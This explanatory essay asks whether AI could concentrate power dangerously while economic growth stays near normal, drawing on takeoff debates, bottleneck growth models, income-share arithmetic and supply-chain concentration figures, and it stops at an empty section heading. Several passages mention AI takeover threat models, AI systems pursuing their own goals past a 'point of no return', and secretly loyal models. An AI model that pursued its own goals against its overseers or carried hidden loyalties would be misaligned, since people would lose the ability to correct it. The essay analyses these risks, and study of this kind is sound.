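# How AI could concentrate power dangerously without explosive economic growth

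## What has to be judged, and the terms needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) may let a few people control decisions that many people now share. Running a large company, fighting a war or keeping control of a government has always required the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. AI systems that do these people's work remove the need for their cooperation.

In the case examined here, called the smooth path, AI keeps improving, some people gain far more from it than others, and the economy as a whole grows at 2 or 3% a year, much as it has for decades. There is no discontinuity, meaning a sudden, visible break such as a jump in capability, a coup or a burst of growth. Most writing on AI and the concentration of power instead assumes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and years of advances arrive within months. The question is whether power is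 concentrating dangerously on the smooth path, and whether existing safeguards would detect this and trigger a response.

### Power, and who holds it

Power is an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. This definition follows Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, which adapts it from the sociologist Max Weber. The paper includes economic, political and military power, as well as epistemic power, which is control over what people know and believe.

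Concentration of power becomes dangerous when a few people can make the decisions that matter most for everyone else, and nobody can check or remove them. The world is some way from that, by the rough measure in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but over two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%.

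"The few" in this definition are human beings. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes two catastrophes that could follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. In a takeover catastrophe, the systems pursue their own goals and dominate humanity. In a misuse catastrophe, they do what their controllers want, and the danger comes from the controllers, since plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power. Alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people give it, guards against takeover but does not stop misuse and may make it easier.

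The border between humans concentrating power and AI systems gaining it is blurry. Rose Hadshar, who researches power concentration at the institute Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that she considers only human power-holders to keep her analysis simple. She expects many of the same forces to drive "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems. The distinction matters more for remedies. In her view, auditing AI models for secret loyalty to one person would help against a coup but would do little about a gradual loss of influence that nobody planned.

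### Slow takeoff and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period between AI at about human level and AI far beyond it. People have argued about its speed since at least 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a blog debate that year between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

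The two sides have not always meant the same thing by a "slow" takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls decades or centuries slow and minutes to days fast. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure economic growth instead. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period.

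Christiano looked at economic output because he thought somebody would build a weaker version of very powerful AI first, and that this version would already be changing the world. In passages that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated, he expected the most powerful systems to arrive in "a world where crazy stuff is already happening".

Slow, in this sense, still means very fast growth, because output has to grow about 19% a year to double in four years. For comparison, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the historical trend at 2.07% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous maximum.

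| | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% | 34 years |
| Slightly faster ordinary growth | 3% | 23 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Explosive growth, at its lower limit | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

The smooth path stays in the top two rows. Neither of Christiano's doublings happens, so his test gives no result, and the economic upheaval that was supposed to alert everybody never happens. Yudkowsky criticized the measure for a different reason. He expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption keep it there whatever is happening in the laboratories. He expects the world to end through an AI takeover, which is very different from the smooth path. But if he is right about output, ordinary growth is no evidence that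 AI itself is progressing slowly.

### The belief that gradual means safe

Many people now hold a reassuring view from the debate without its details. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrased it from conversations he kept having. In his paraphrase, no single project is likely to out-invent the rest of the world, trade and theft spread each advance, and coalitions form against whoever is ahead. So nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chose to. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt, and put regulation in place. Sarma and colleagues describe a gradual view in which weaker systems give warning before stronger ones arrive.

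The belief is therefore that rivals will stay close, institutions will adapt, and warnings will come in time. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

Kokotajlo himself argued against the claim about rivals. If AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, a project three years ahead would have the equivalent of a thirty-year lead, and he thought a great power with such a lead could have conquered the world. He put the chance of some project reaching that position at 30% or more. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called one of the key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. Either way, the arithmetic depends on the tenfold speed-up, so it gives less support to worries about a slower world.

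A more awkward problem with relying on rivals is that they may not spread power very far, even if they watch one another closely. Hadshar agreed with her interviewer that the executives of several evenly matched companies could together hold intolerable power, as could the central committee of a joint international project.

On institutions, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, supply a useful piece of notation. They write the gap between what AI can do and what society can control as

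G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_control stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. The gap widens whenever the first term grows faster than the second, and that can happen when both grow slowly. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, as they admit. They add that a widening gap may still leave a comfortable margin, while a constant one may already be unsafe. What the notation does make plain is that a slow pace gives institutions time, and that the time is worth something only if they use it.

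*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the best recent case for expecting society to react. Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual catastrophe include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that their societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He finds this implausible on historical, political and psychological grounds. He expects mobilisation and conflict, and perhaps a "social singularity", a rupture that people cause in anticipation of advanced AI, before the technology itself forces one.

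If Jedlička is right, the smooth path may not stay smooth, which is a good reason not to treat it as a forecast. His argument is a weaker reason for reassurance, because his list of social mechanisms also includes counter-mobilisation and lock-in, and the public may react strongly to something other than the concentration of power. Hadshar gives the example of voters who fear for their incomes and press for better handouts, while nobody presses for better checks on the people who provide them.

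She also concedes the belief in its purest form, saying she would expect human institutions to respond in time if change really stayed at business-as-usual speeds throughout. She does not find such speeds plausible. But the smooth path assumes business as usual only for total output, and leaves open how fast ownership, armed force or control of information changes hands.

### Why the smooth case needs its own study

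The best-known story of extreme power concentration begins with an intelligence explosion. In the fictional scenario that 80,000 Hours uses to illustrate its profile, a company called Apex AI sets one off in 2029 by building a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. Alarmed, the US government merges all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a classified council of nine. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

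By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox that would give the combined company 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if he blocks it, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the US economy has tripled, which is growth of about 20% a year if measured from 2029, and other countries have stagnated. The executives of the two firms could seize control outright by then, but they don't need to.

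Without explosive growth, Apex would not gain its sudden lead, the government would have no reason to panic, and the economy would not triple. But much of the story does not require unusual growth. An overseer could still take advice from a company it oversees, a state could still live on taxes from AI firms, and citizens could still ask the merging companies' own products whether the merger is a good idea. The story also gives little support to the belief that close rivals prevent dangerous concentrations of power, since Apex had close rivals from the start.

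Hadshar sorts the routes in much the same way. A company would need a very large intelligence explosion to secretly build a robot army, and she thinks a company or country would also need one for its economy to outgrow the rest of the world combined. A head of state would not need one to fill the armed forces with personally loyal AI systems, and could buy those systems from several competing suppliers. She expects many of the economic routes to open late, possibly after a long gradual period. She thinks control of information may matter more in slower worlds, because such control takes time to turn into power.

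The research literature ties the danger mostly to speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that states, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only as long as none is far cleverer and more effective than the rest, and that an intelligence explosion could change that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats automated coups and permanent economic dominance as challenges for a period of very rapid change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists lagging institutions and power imbalances among the features that distinguish rapid progress from gradual progress. None of these works tests whether gradual progress lacks those features, though a reader could easily conclude that it does.

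The economy could stay on the smooth path even if AI becomes very capable. Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously as a near-term possibility, but they allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

### When concentration counts as dangerous

The definition of dangerous concentration turns on how few people hold power, over what, under which checks, and how reversibly.

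There is no exact threshold for "how few". Hadshar describes a range, from a handful of people who in practice make the political decisions to a fairly broad set of organisations whose rise makes elections largely meaningless. A useful measure is the number of people whose agreement a decision needs, regardless of how many organisations there are. Power may be less concentrated in one firm with ten thousand employees who can refuse an order than in three firms whose owners give their orders to machines.

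As 80,000 Hours points out, no institution today, not even the most powerful government in the world, makes all the important decisions, so a group that took over one country in a coup could still be far from controlling them all. The decisions to watch are those that shape many others: which AI systems companies build, who may use them, who receives the income, who commands armed force, and what the public can find out.

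Checks on power have to work in practice, and their existence on paper is little evidence that they do. Russia, to take Hadshar's example, holds elections. Political scientists call the step-by-step weakening of checks on an elected leader, mostly by legal means, executive aggrandizement, and it can leave every court and parliament standing. Stead and Hobbs also point to informal checks. Heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them, company leaders have relied on boards and executives, and ordinary people have been able to withhold their labour. A practical test of whether a check works is who could say no, and what would happen to them if they did.

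Reversibility is the hardest criterion to apply. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. 80,000 Hours explains how AI might produce one: people whose work has no value cannot strike, AI systems could carry out a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, and a single world power would face no outside enemy. Hadshar is sceptical of claims about "forever", but thinks such an order would be worth preventing even if it lasted ten years. "Dangerous" sets a lower bar than "extreme" because nobody can prove in advance that an arrangement is permanent, and waiting for proof would leave it too late to act. An observer can instead estimate how many people would have to act together to undo the arrangement, what they would risk, and whether undoing it is getting harder.

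A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone predicting catastrophe has to show how influence turns into harm and why correction fails, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. They add that handing authority to AI systems is not in itself permanent disempowerment, as long as people keep real decision rights, alternatives, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that a concentrated future might be rich, that rulers who felt secure would have less reason to repress anyone, and that a developer without competitors would not have to skimp on safety. It does not find this hopeful case compelling, and cites the Khmer Rouge, who held unchecked power and murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

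The objection is sound. If the criteria are met, everyone's prospects depend on the goodwill and good sense of a few people whose mistakes nobody else can correct. That is a danger in the ordinary sense of the word, and it justifies precautions, but the claim that catastrophe will follow needs further evidence.

### The order of the judgement

Someone judging a real case should start with shares rather than totals, checking whether fewer people hold a growing share of income, armed force and information while output grows as usual. One share to watch is the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work. They should then ask who is gaining, and whether those gains give them power over governments, soldiers or what people believe. Finally, they can check whether power has concentrated this way before without a burst of growth, and how much resistance it met.

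Safeguards are judged after that, because a safeguard can only be tested against a particular path. Many safeguards act only after a trigger, which can be an event, level, speed or declaration, and each of these has to be checked for whether the smooth path would ever set it off. Others are always in force and only need to be checked for strength. There is a case for designing something new only where both kinds fall short.

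## Describing the scenario: how shares can shift while growth stays normal

Focusing on shares of output rather than total output assumes that the total will keep growing at a normal rate. Many people who work on AI expect instead that machines able to do most human work would make output grow much faster. If they are right, this scenario of normal growth won't happen.

### Why capable AI might barely change growth

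A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the people using one are not 100 million times more productive. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes this comparison in a passage in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year throughout those decades.

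*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives the usual explanation. Making almost anything takes many tasks. Automation makes some of them cheap and plentiful, but others still take human time, and these slow tasks limit total output. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who noticed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, people want only so much of them, and spending moves elsewhere.

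How much the slow tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in a task's relative price leads buyers to use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it. Output stays limited even with unlimited amounts of some tasks as long as the elasticity is below one, but at one or above, a single unlimited task would make output unlimited.

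Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines do some tasks for nothing and in unlimited amounts. Write s for the share of all costs that those tasks account for now, and σ for the elasticity. Output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Suppose AI makes tasks worth 20% of costs free, and the elasticity σ is 0.5. The exponent is 1 and output rises by 25%, assuming that the workers and machines that did those tasks add nothing elsewhere. If they all move to the remaining tasks and are just as useful there, the exponent becomes 1 / (1 − σ), which is 2, and output rises by 56%. Spread over 30 years, that is 1.5% a year. This is the largest gain possible with a fixed amount of labour and capital. Investing part of the gain in more machines could raise it somewhat.

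Not all of the 1.5% would add to the present trend. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not account for, if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950. Automation already accounts for most ordinary growth, so AI would partly replace the contribution of earlier machines.

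The argument fails when machines can do nearly everything. The table shows the same calculation for larger shares of costs, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and that everyone moves to the remaining tasks.

| Share of costs that AI makes free | Output multiplies by | Added growth per year, over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.5% |
| 33% | 2.25 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 17% |
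| 95% | 400 | 22% |

Growth stops looking normal once the tasks AI takes over make up somewhere around half of all costs. It would also look abnormal if the change were fast, since making the same 20% of costs free within five years would add about 9% a year to output. All of this depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Aghion and colleagues show that if it is below one, growth explodes only if machines can do every task, but if it is exactly one, growth can explode when they do a large enough fraction.

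Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and simulate two futures, which they regard as the extremes. In both, AI automates research as well as production. If machines keep gaining on people at the pace they have in American private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are only 13% richer than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, nears 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

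These numbers are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over since the middle of the last century, a step they themselves call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. A more important limitation for anyone worried about power is that a single process automates both goods and research in their model, so it can't represent a world in which AI research advances rapidly while hospitals and building sites operate much as before.

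Others reject the timetable. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of a talk by Jones sensible but still predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

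### Growth, productivity and forecasts in 2026

US economic growth has not been explosive so far. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). That is fast for a rich country, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth of 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% one quarter later and 0.2% at the end of that year.

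Productivity, or output per hour of work, has also grown at close to its usual rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts its growth at 2.4% over the whole year, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth was faster in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 4.9%, up from a first estimate of 3.6%. Business output has grown 2.7% a year since the end of 2019, well short of the 4.2% at which Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation begins. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that economists expect spending on AI to bring significant productivity gains, and that the jump in productivity could explain why firms have hired so few people while output grew.

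Forecasters mostly expect economic growth to stay close to normal. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public about growth in the American economy. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with usual baselines of 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long run.

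The economists' forecasts for rapid progress are more revealing. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while matching them on cost and reliability. Even then, they expected growth of only 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest 10% of households to hold 80% of all wealth. These forecasts closely resemble the smooth path, although the economists were not asked to imagine it. However, the richest 10% are millions of households, far more than "a few people".

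The forecasts deserve some caution. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* covered 69 economists and ended in February 2026, and AI has advanced a good deal since then. The answers also varied much more under rapid progress than without it. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it would arrive, which fits Coey's diagnosis.

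Earlier estimates differ even more. In Karger and colleagues' review, the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is at the low end, at about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expects 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries most exposed to AI. At the high end, *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

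In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also expect ordinary growth, but for a different reason. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, which can transform society but take decades to do it because people and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. They still list concentration of power among the large-scale harms that even normal AI may bring.

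They have since said where the view stops applying. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, the process that drives an intelligence explosion. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as transformative but still expect the pace of transformation to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what the systems can do.

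Recursive self-improvement is the biggest challenge to the assumption that growth stays normal, because a partial form of it has begun. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how developers already use AI to filter training data, write better code and set up experiments. The post distinguishes faster progress in the models from faster change in the economy, which depends on deployment and adoption. Its author suspects that more capable AI will remove fewer of the obstacles to both than people assume.

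Economic theory partly supports that suspicion. In Aghion and colleagues' model of research, automating a fixed part of research brings a one-off gain in the usual case. Growth rises permanently if machines keep taking over more of the work, and it explodes once they do all of it. Forecasters can therefore learn more from how much human work remains in AI research than from quarterly growth figures.

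On this evidence, a few decades of ordinary growth are quite possible, but it would be unwise to count on them or to take them as a sign that AI research had been slow.

### Who gets paid at a bottleneck

The bottleneck models offer less support for the other half of the scenario, in which a few people's share of income keeps rising. When automation makes something plentiful, its price falls, and if the elasticity of substitution is below one, its share of total income falls too.

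Aghion and colleagues describe two opposing effects on the share of income that goes to capital, meaning the owners of machines, software and other productive property. Automating more tasks raises that share, while making the machines cheaper lowers it. In one of their simulations, machines end up doing almost every task and growth settles at a steady rate, yet workers still receive about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks that only people can do have become so valuable. In another, automation comes in bursts, and the economy passes through a period of slow growth and a high capital share, which they think looks somewhat like the recent United States.

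So a world with bottlenecks can have normal growth and a large shift of income, but bottlenecks don't guarantee that shift. In these models, competition pushes prices down to costs. A group of AI owners could keep gaining only if it escaped that competition or also owned whatever had become scarce. Normal growth doesn't indicate whether either condition holds.

### The arithmetic of shares

The growth of total income is an average of the growth of its parts, weighted by their shares. If a group has a share s of all income, its income grows at rate a, and everyone else's grows at rate b, then the total grows at

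g = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Take a group that starts with 5% of income and grows 10% a year in an economy that always grows 3%. Its share after t years is

share(t) = 5% × e^(0.07t),

where 0.07 is the gap between the two growth rates and growth compounds continuously. The group has 30% of all income after about 26 years and 50% after about 33. (With growth that compounds once a year, the dates move to about 27 and 35 years.)

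| Years | Growth of total income | Group's share | Everyone else's income (start = 100) | Growth of everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 100 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3% | 10% | 128 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 3% | 20% | 153 | 1.2% |
| 25.6 | 3% | 30% | 159 | 0% |
| 30 | 3% | 41% | 153 | −1.8% |
| 32.9 | 3% | 50% | 141 | −4% |

For a quarter of a century, nobody's income has to fall. People outside the group get richer every year, though slightly more slowly than the year before. Once the group receives 30% of all income, its 10% growth adds three percentage points to the total, which is the economy's entire growth. After that, everyone else's income shrinks. When the group receives half of all income, other people are still 41% better off than at the start, but their income is falling by 4% a year.

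The example is not a forecast. Growth of 10% a year for 33 years multiplies the group's income by 27, and after another ten years at that rate the group would have all of the world's income. AI companies' revenues have recently grown much faster than 10% a year, but from far smaller bases. The starting share is also high, since no company today earns as much as 1% of world output. A group that started with 0.5% would need a further 33 years to reach 5%.

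A gentler version may be more realistic. If the group's income grows 5% a year and everyone else's grows 2%, the group's share of total income takes about 98 years to rise from 5% to 50%. Total growth rises from just over 2% to 3.5% a year, and by the end everyone else is about seven times richer than at the start. No generation's income falls, so few people would see a reason to object.

Total growth can still reveal some shifts in shares. Suppose the group's income grows 10% a year and the group takes nothing from anyone, so other people's income keeps growing at the original 2.6%. Total growth then rises to 4% after 20 years and 6.3% after 40, when the group's share reaches half, and somebody would notice that increase. Total growth can stay steady during a fast shift only if other people's incomes grow more slowly than before. If they keep growing at the original rate, the shift must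 be slow to go unnoticed.

The shift therefore shows up in the distribution of income, and it is visible sooner in the group's share than in the growth of everyone else's income. In the worked example, the group's share doubles in the first ten years. Over the same period, everyone else's income growth slips from 2.6% to 2.2%, a change too small to detect in figures that swing by four points from one quarter to the next. Ordinary people's incomes take more than 20 years to stagnate, and by then the group has over a fifth of all income.

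Growth can stay flat even as AI transforms broad sectors of the economy, as Coey (2025) points out. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, the share of income going to capital may eventually rise to 100%, fall to zero or stay about where it is, depending on whether some tasks always need people. These outcomes would mean very different societies, but their growth rates are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

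The American figures for 2026 show why both growth and the labour share matter. Productivity grew at close to its long-run average rate over the year, but the labour share in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for private business outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year after inflation, less than a third as fast as productivity.

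A falling labour share is weak evidence by itself that power is concentrating. The share can fall for reasons unconnected with AI. It also doesn't distinguish among people who receive income from property, from a pensioner with a few shares to the founder of an AI company. Power would be far more concentrated if half of all income went to a dozen people than if it went to a million shareholders. A fall in the labour share is therefore a reason to find out who receives the income.

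### A point of no return before faster growth

Kokotajlo made a related argument in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He was worried about AI systems with goals of their own, and wanted to know when people would lose most of their ability to do anything about them. He called this the point of no return, though he acknowledged it would probably be a drawn-out period. Many of his colleagues tracked AI by its expected effect on world output, but he thought the point of no return could easily come years before output growth sped up.

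He reasons that faster economic growth and people losing control of the future are both effects of advances in AI, and that each follows some set of abilities after some delay. Unless the abilities and the delays are closely matched, there is no reason for the two events to coincide, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says they will.

He then gives reasons why AI might shift power before it speeds up growth. Speeding up the whole economy means automating many jobs, which requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. One very clever system could be the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Growth also requires developing and testing new products, building factories and overcoming established firms, which can take longer than a war or political struggle. In a cold war, states might keep their best AI off the market. His historical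 example is European expansion, most of which happened before world growth accelerated.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the point more generally, without having Kokotajlo's scenarios in mind. Faster growth requires AI to remove nearly all the weak links in production, which delays the gains. But serious harm may take only one weak link, as in Jones's example of somebody using AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system. Weak links may therefore also make the risks arrive sooner.

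Kokotajlo calls his argument inconclusive and accepts that the point of no return might arrive together with faster growth, or years after it. He shows that growth is an unreliable warning sign, but he doesn't show that power will concentrate while growth stays normal.

His essay also fits the smooth path imperfectly. In most of his scenarios the AI systems themselves take over. Only a few involve people using AI against other people, such as a company or government project that uses its systems to win the argument over whether it is being careful enough. He also imagines a gap of some years before an enormous acceleration, with growth jumping from 3% a year to 300% in one scenario. On the smooth path the acceleration never comes, so anything that makes AI too weak or too expensive to change the economy might also make it too weak to change who rules.

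He considers the objection that AI can be useful to the economy in far more ways than it can be fatal, so some acceleration should come first. He replies that noticeable growth might require automating 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI would probably have at least one dangerous ability. The 30% is a guess, and the reply works well only if automation is slow. By the formula for bottlenecks, making tasks worth 30% of costs free would roughly double output at an elasticity of 0.5, if everyone moved to other work. Over 30 years, that is 2.4% a year, which could easily be mistaken for a period of good but ordinary growth. Over five years, it is about 15% a year, which would be obvious to everyone.

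Safeguards also cannot use a point of no return as a trigger, because nobody can observe one when it happens. Kokotajlo prefers a vague definition of what matters to a precise measure of something else, which is reasonable in forecasting but does not help a regulator much. He does agree that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better guide than world output, and market value at least shows who is gaining.

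The most important objection to the smooth path comes from the bottleneck models themselves, because taking and keeping power is also a chain of tasks. Somebody has to collect the taxes, guard the buildings, write the orders and carry them out, and a ruler who has automated nine-tenths of this still depends on the people who do the rest. If those people can refuse, they limit the ruler just as the remaining workers limit economic growth. Kokotajlo's argument holds only where power requires fewer tasks than growth does, and that has to be checked separately for money, armed force and information.

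## Tracing economic power: who owns AI and who earns from it

When somebody asks a chatbot for help with a tax form, money moves along a chain of companies. The application's maker pays the developer of the model behind it. The developer rents computers from a cloud company, which bought its chips from a designer such as Nvidia. Nvidia pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the chips and join them to fast memory, a step called packaging. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each company's profit belongs to its shareholders.

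Each company earns something from the tax form and could refuse to supply the next, but a company can be strong in one of these respects and weak in the other. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why using the standard result that a 1% rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product by 1% times the input's share of that cost. If a metal makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling the metal's price makes the chip only 0.1% more expensive, but without the metal nobody can make the chip. Gallium is such a metal, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Tracing economic power therefore requires finding out who earns money and also, at each link, who could refuse to supply the next and how long it would take to replace them.

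### Measuring concentration at each link

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equally sized firms score 1,000. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same score.

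The cloud market makes a good example because its shares are public. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba have 4% each, SpaceX has 3%, and CoreWeave, Salesforce and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have 2% each. The sum is

26² + 19² + 16² + (2 × 4²) + 3² + (3 × 2²) = 1,346.

The remaining firms have about 1% each or less and hardly change the total. The market is about as concentrated as one with seven or eight equal firms, well below the American threshold. It is also slightly less concentrated than a year earlier, when the three largest firms alone contributed 1,410 points, compared with 1,293 now. Their combined share had previously been rising slowly. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61%, 62% and 63% in three successive years.

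Other links are far more concentrated. The figures below come from Akimitsu, except for the cloud index just calculated and the AI chip index, which is a minimum because it includes only the square of Nvidia's share.

| Link in the chain | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,400 |
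| Fast memory for AI chips | largest of three firms, 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud services | Amazon, 26% | about 1,350 |
| Use of AI models | largest developer, 19% | about 1,150 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses mostly on model developers, the least concentrated part of the chain. This is a useful correction, but the figure for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Its users are unusually willing to switch models, and its data exclude the many people who use ChatGPT directly, so 1,150 probably understates how concentrated the market is.

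Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated even as the cloud market becomes slightly less so. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* puts Google's share of all the AI computing power sold since 2022 at about 25%. If the other four companies had equal shares, the five together would add up to an HHI of only about 1,150, so their boards can control nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power while the index stays well below the threshold.

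About three-quarters of Google's computing capacity comes from chips it designed itself, and these chips provide nearly a fifth of the world total. Nvidia therefore cannot have supplied much more than four-fifths of the world's computing power, however large its share of chip sales.

AI developers do not always own the computers they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave,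 and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its direct competitors.

An AI developer that rents computing capacity from a rival is vulnerable if the two fall out. The rival is vulnerable too, because a half-empty data centre loses money quickly. Which company would suffer more depends on how soon the developer could find other capacity and how soon the rival could find another customer. Market shares do not measure either.

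The index has a more basic limitation for judging the smooth path, because it measures how firms divide a market, not how large the market is. If ten equal firms earned all the income of the growing group in the worked example, their HHI would stay at 1,000 for 33 years while their share of the whole economy's income rose from 5% to 50%. The cloud market is still far from that size. Spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of roughly half a percent of world output, but it had grown 55% in a year.

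### Why AI markets tend to concentrate

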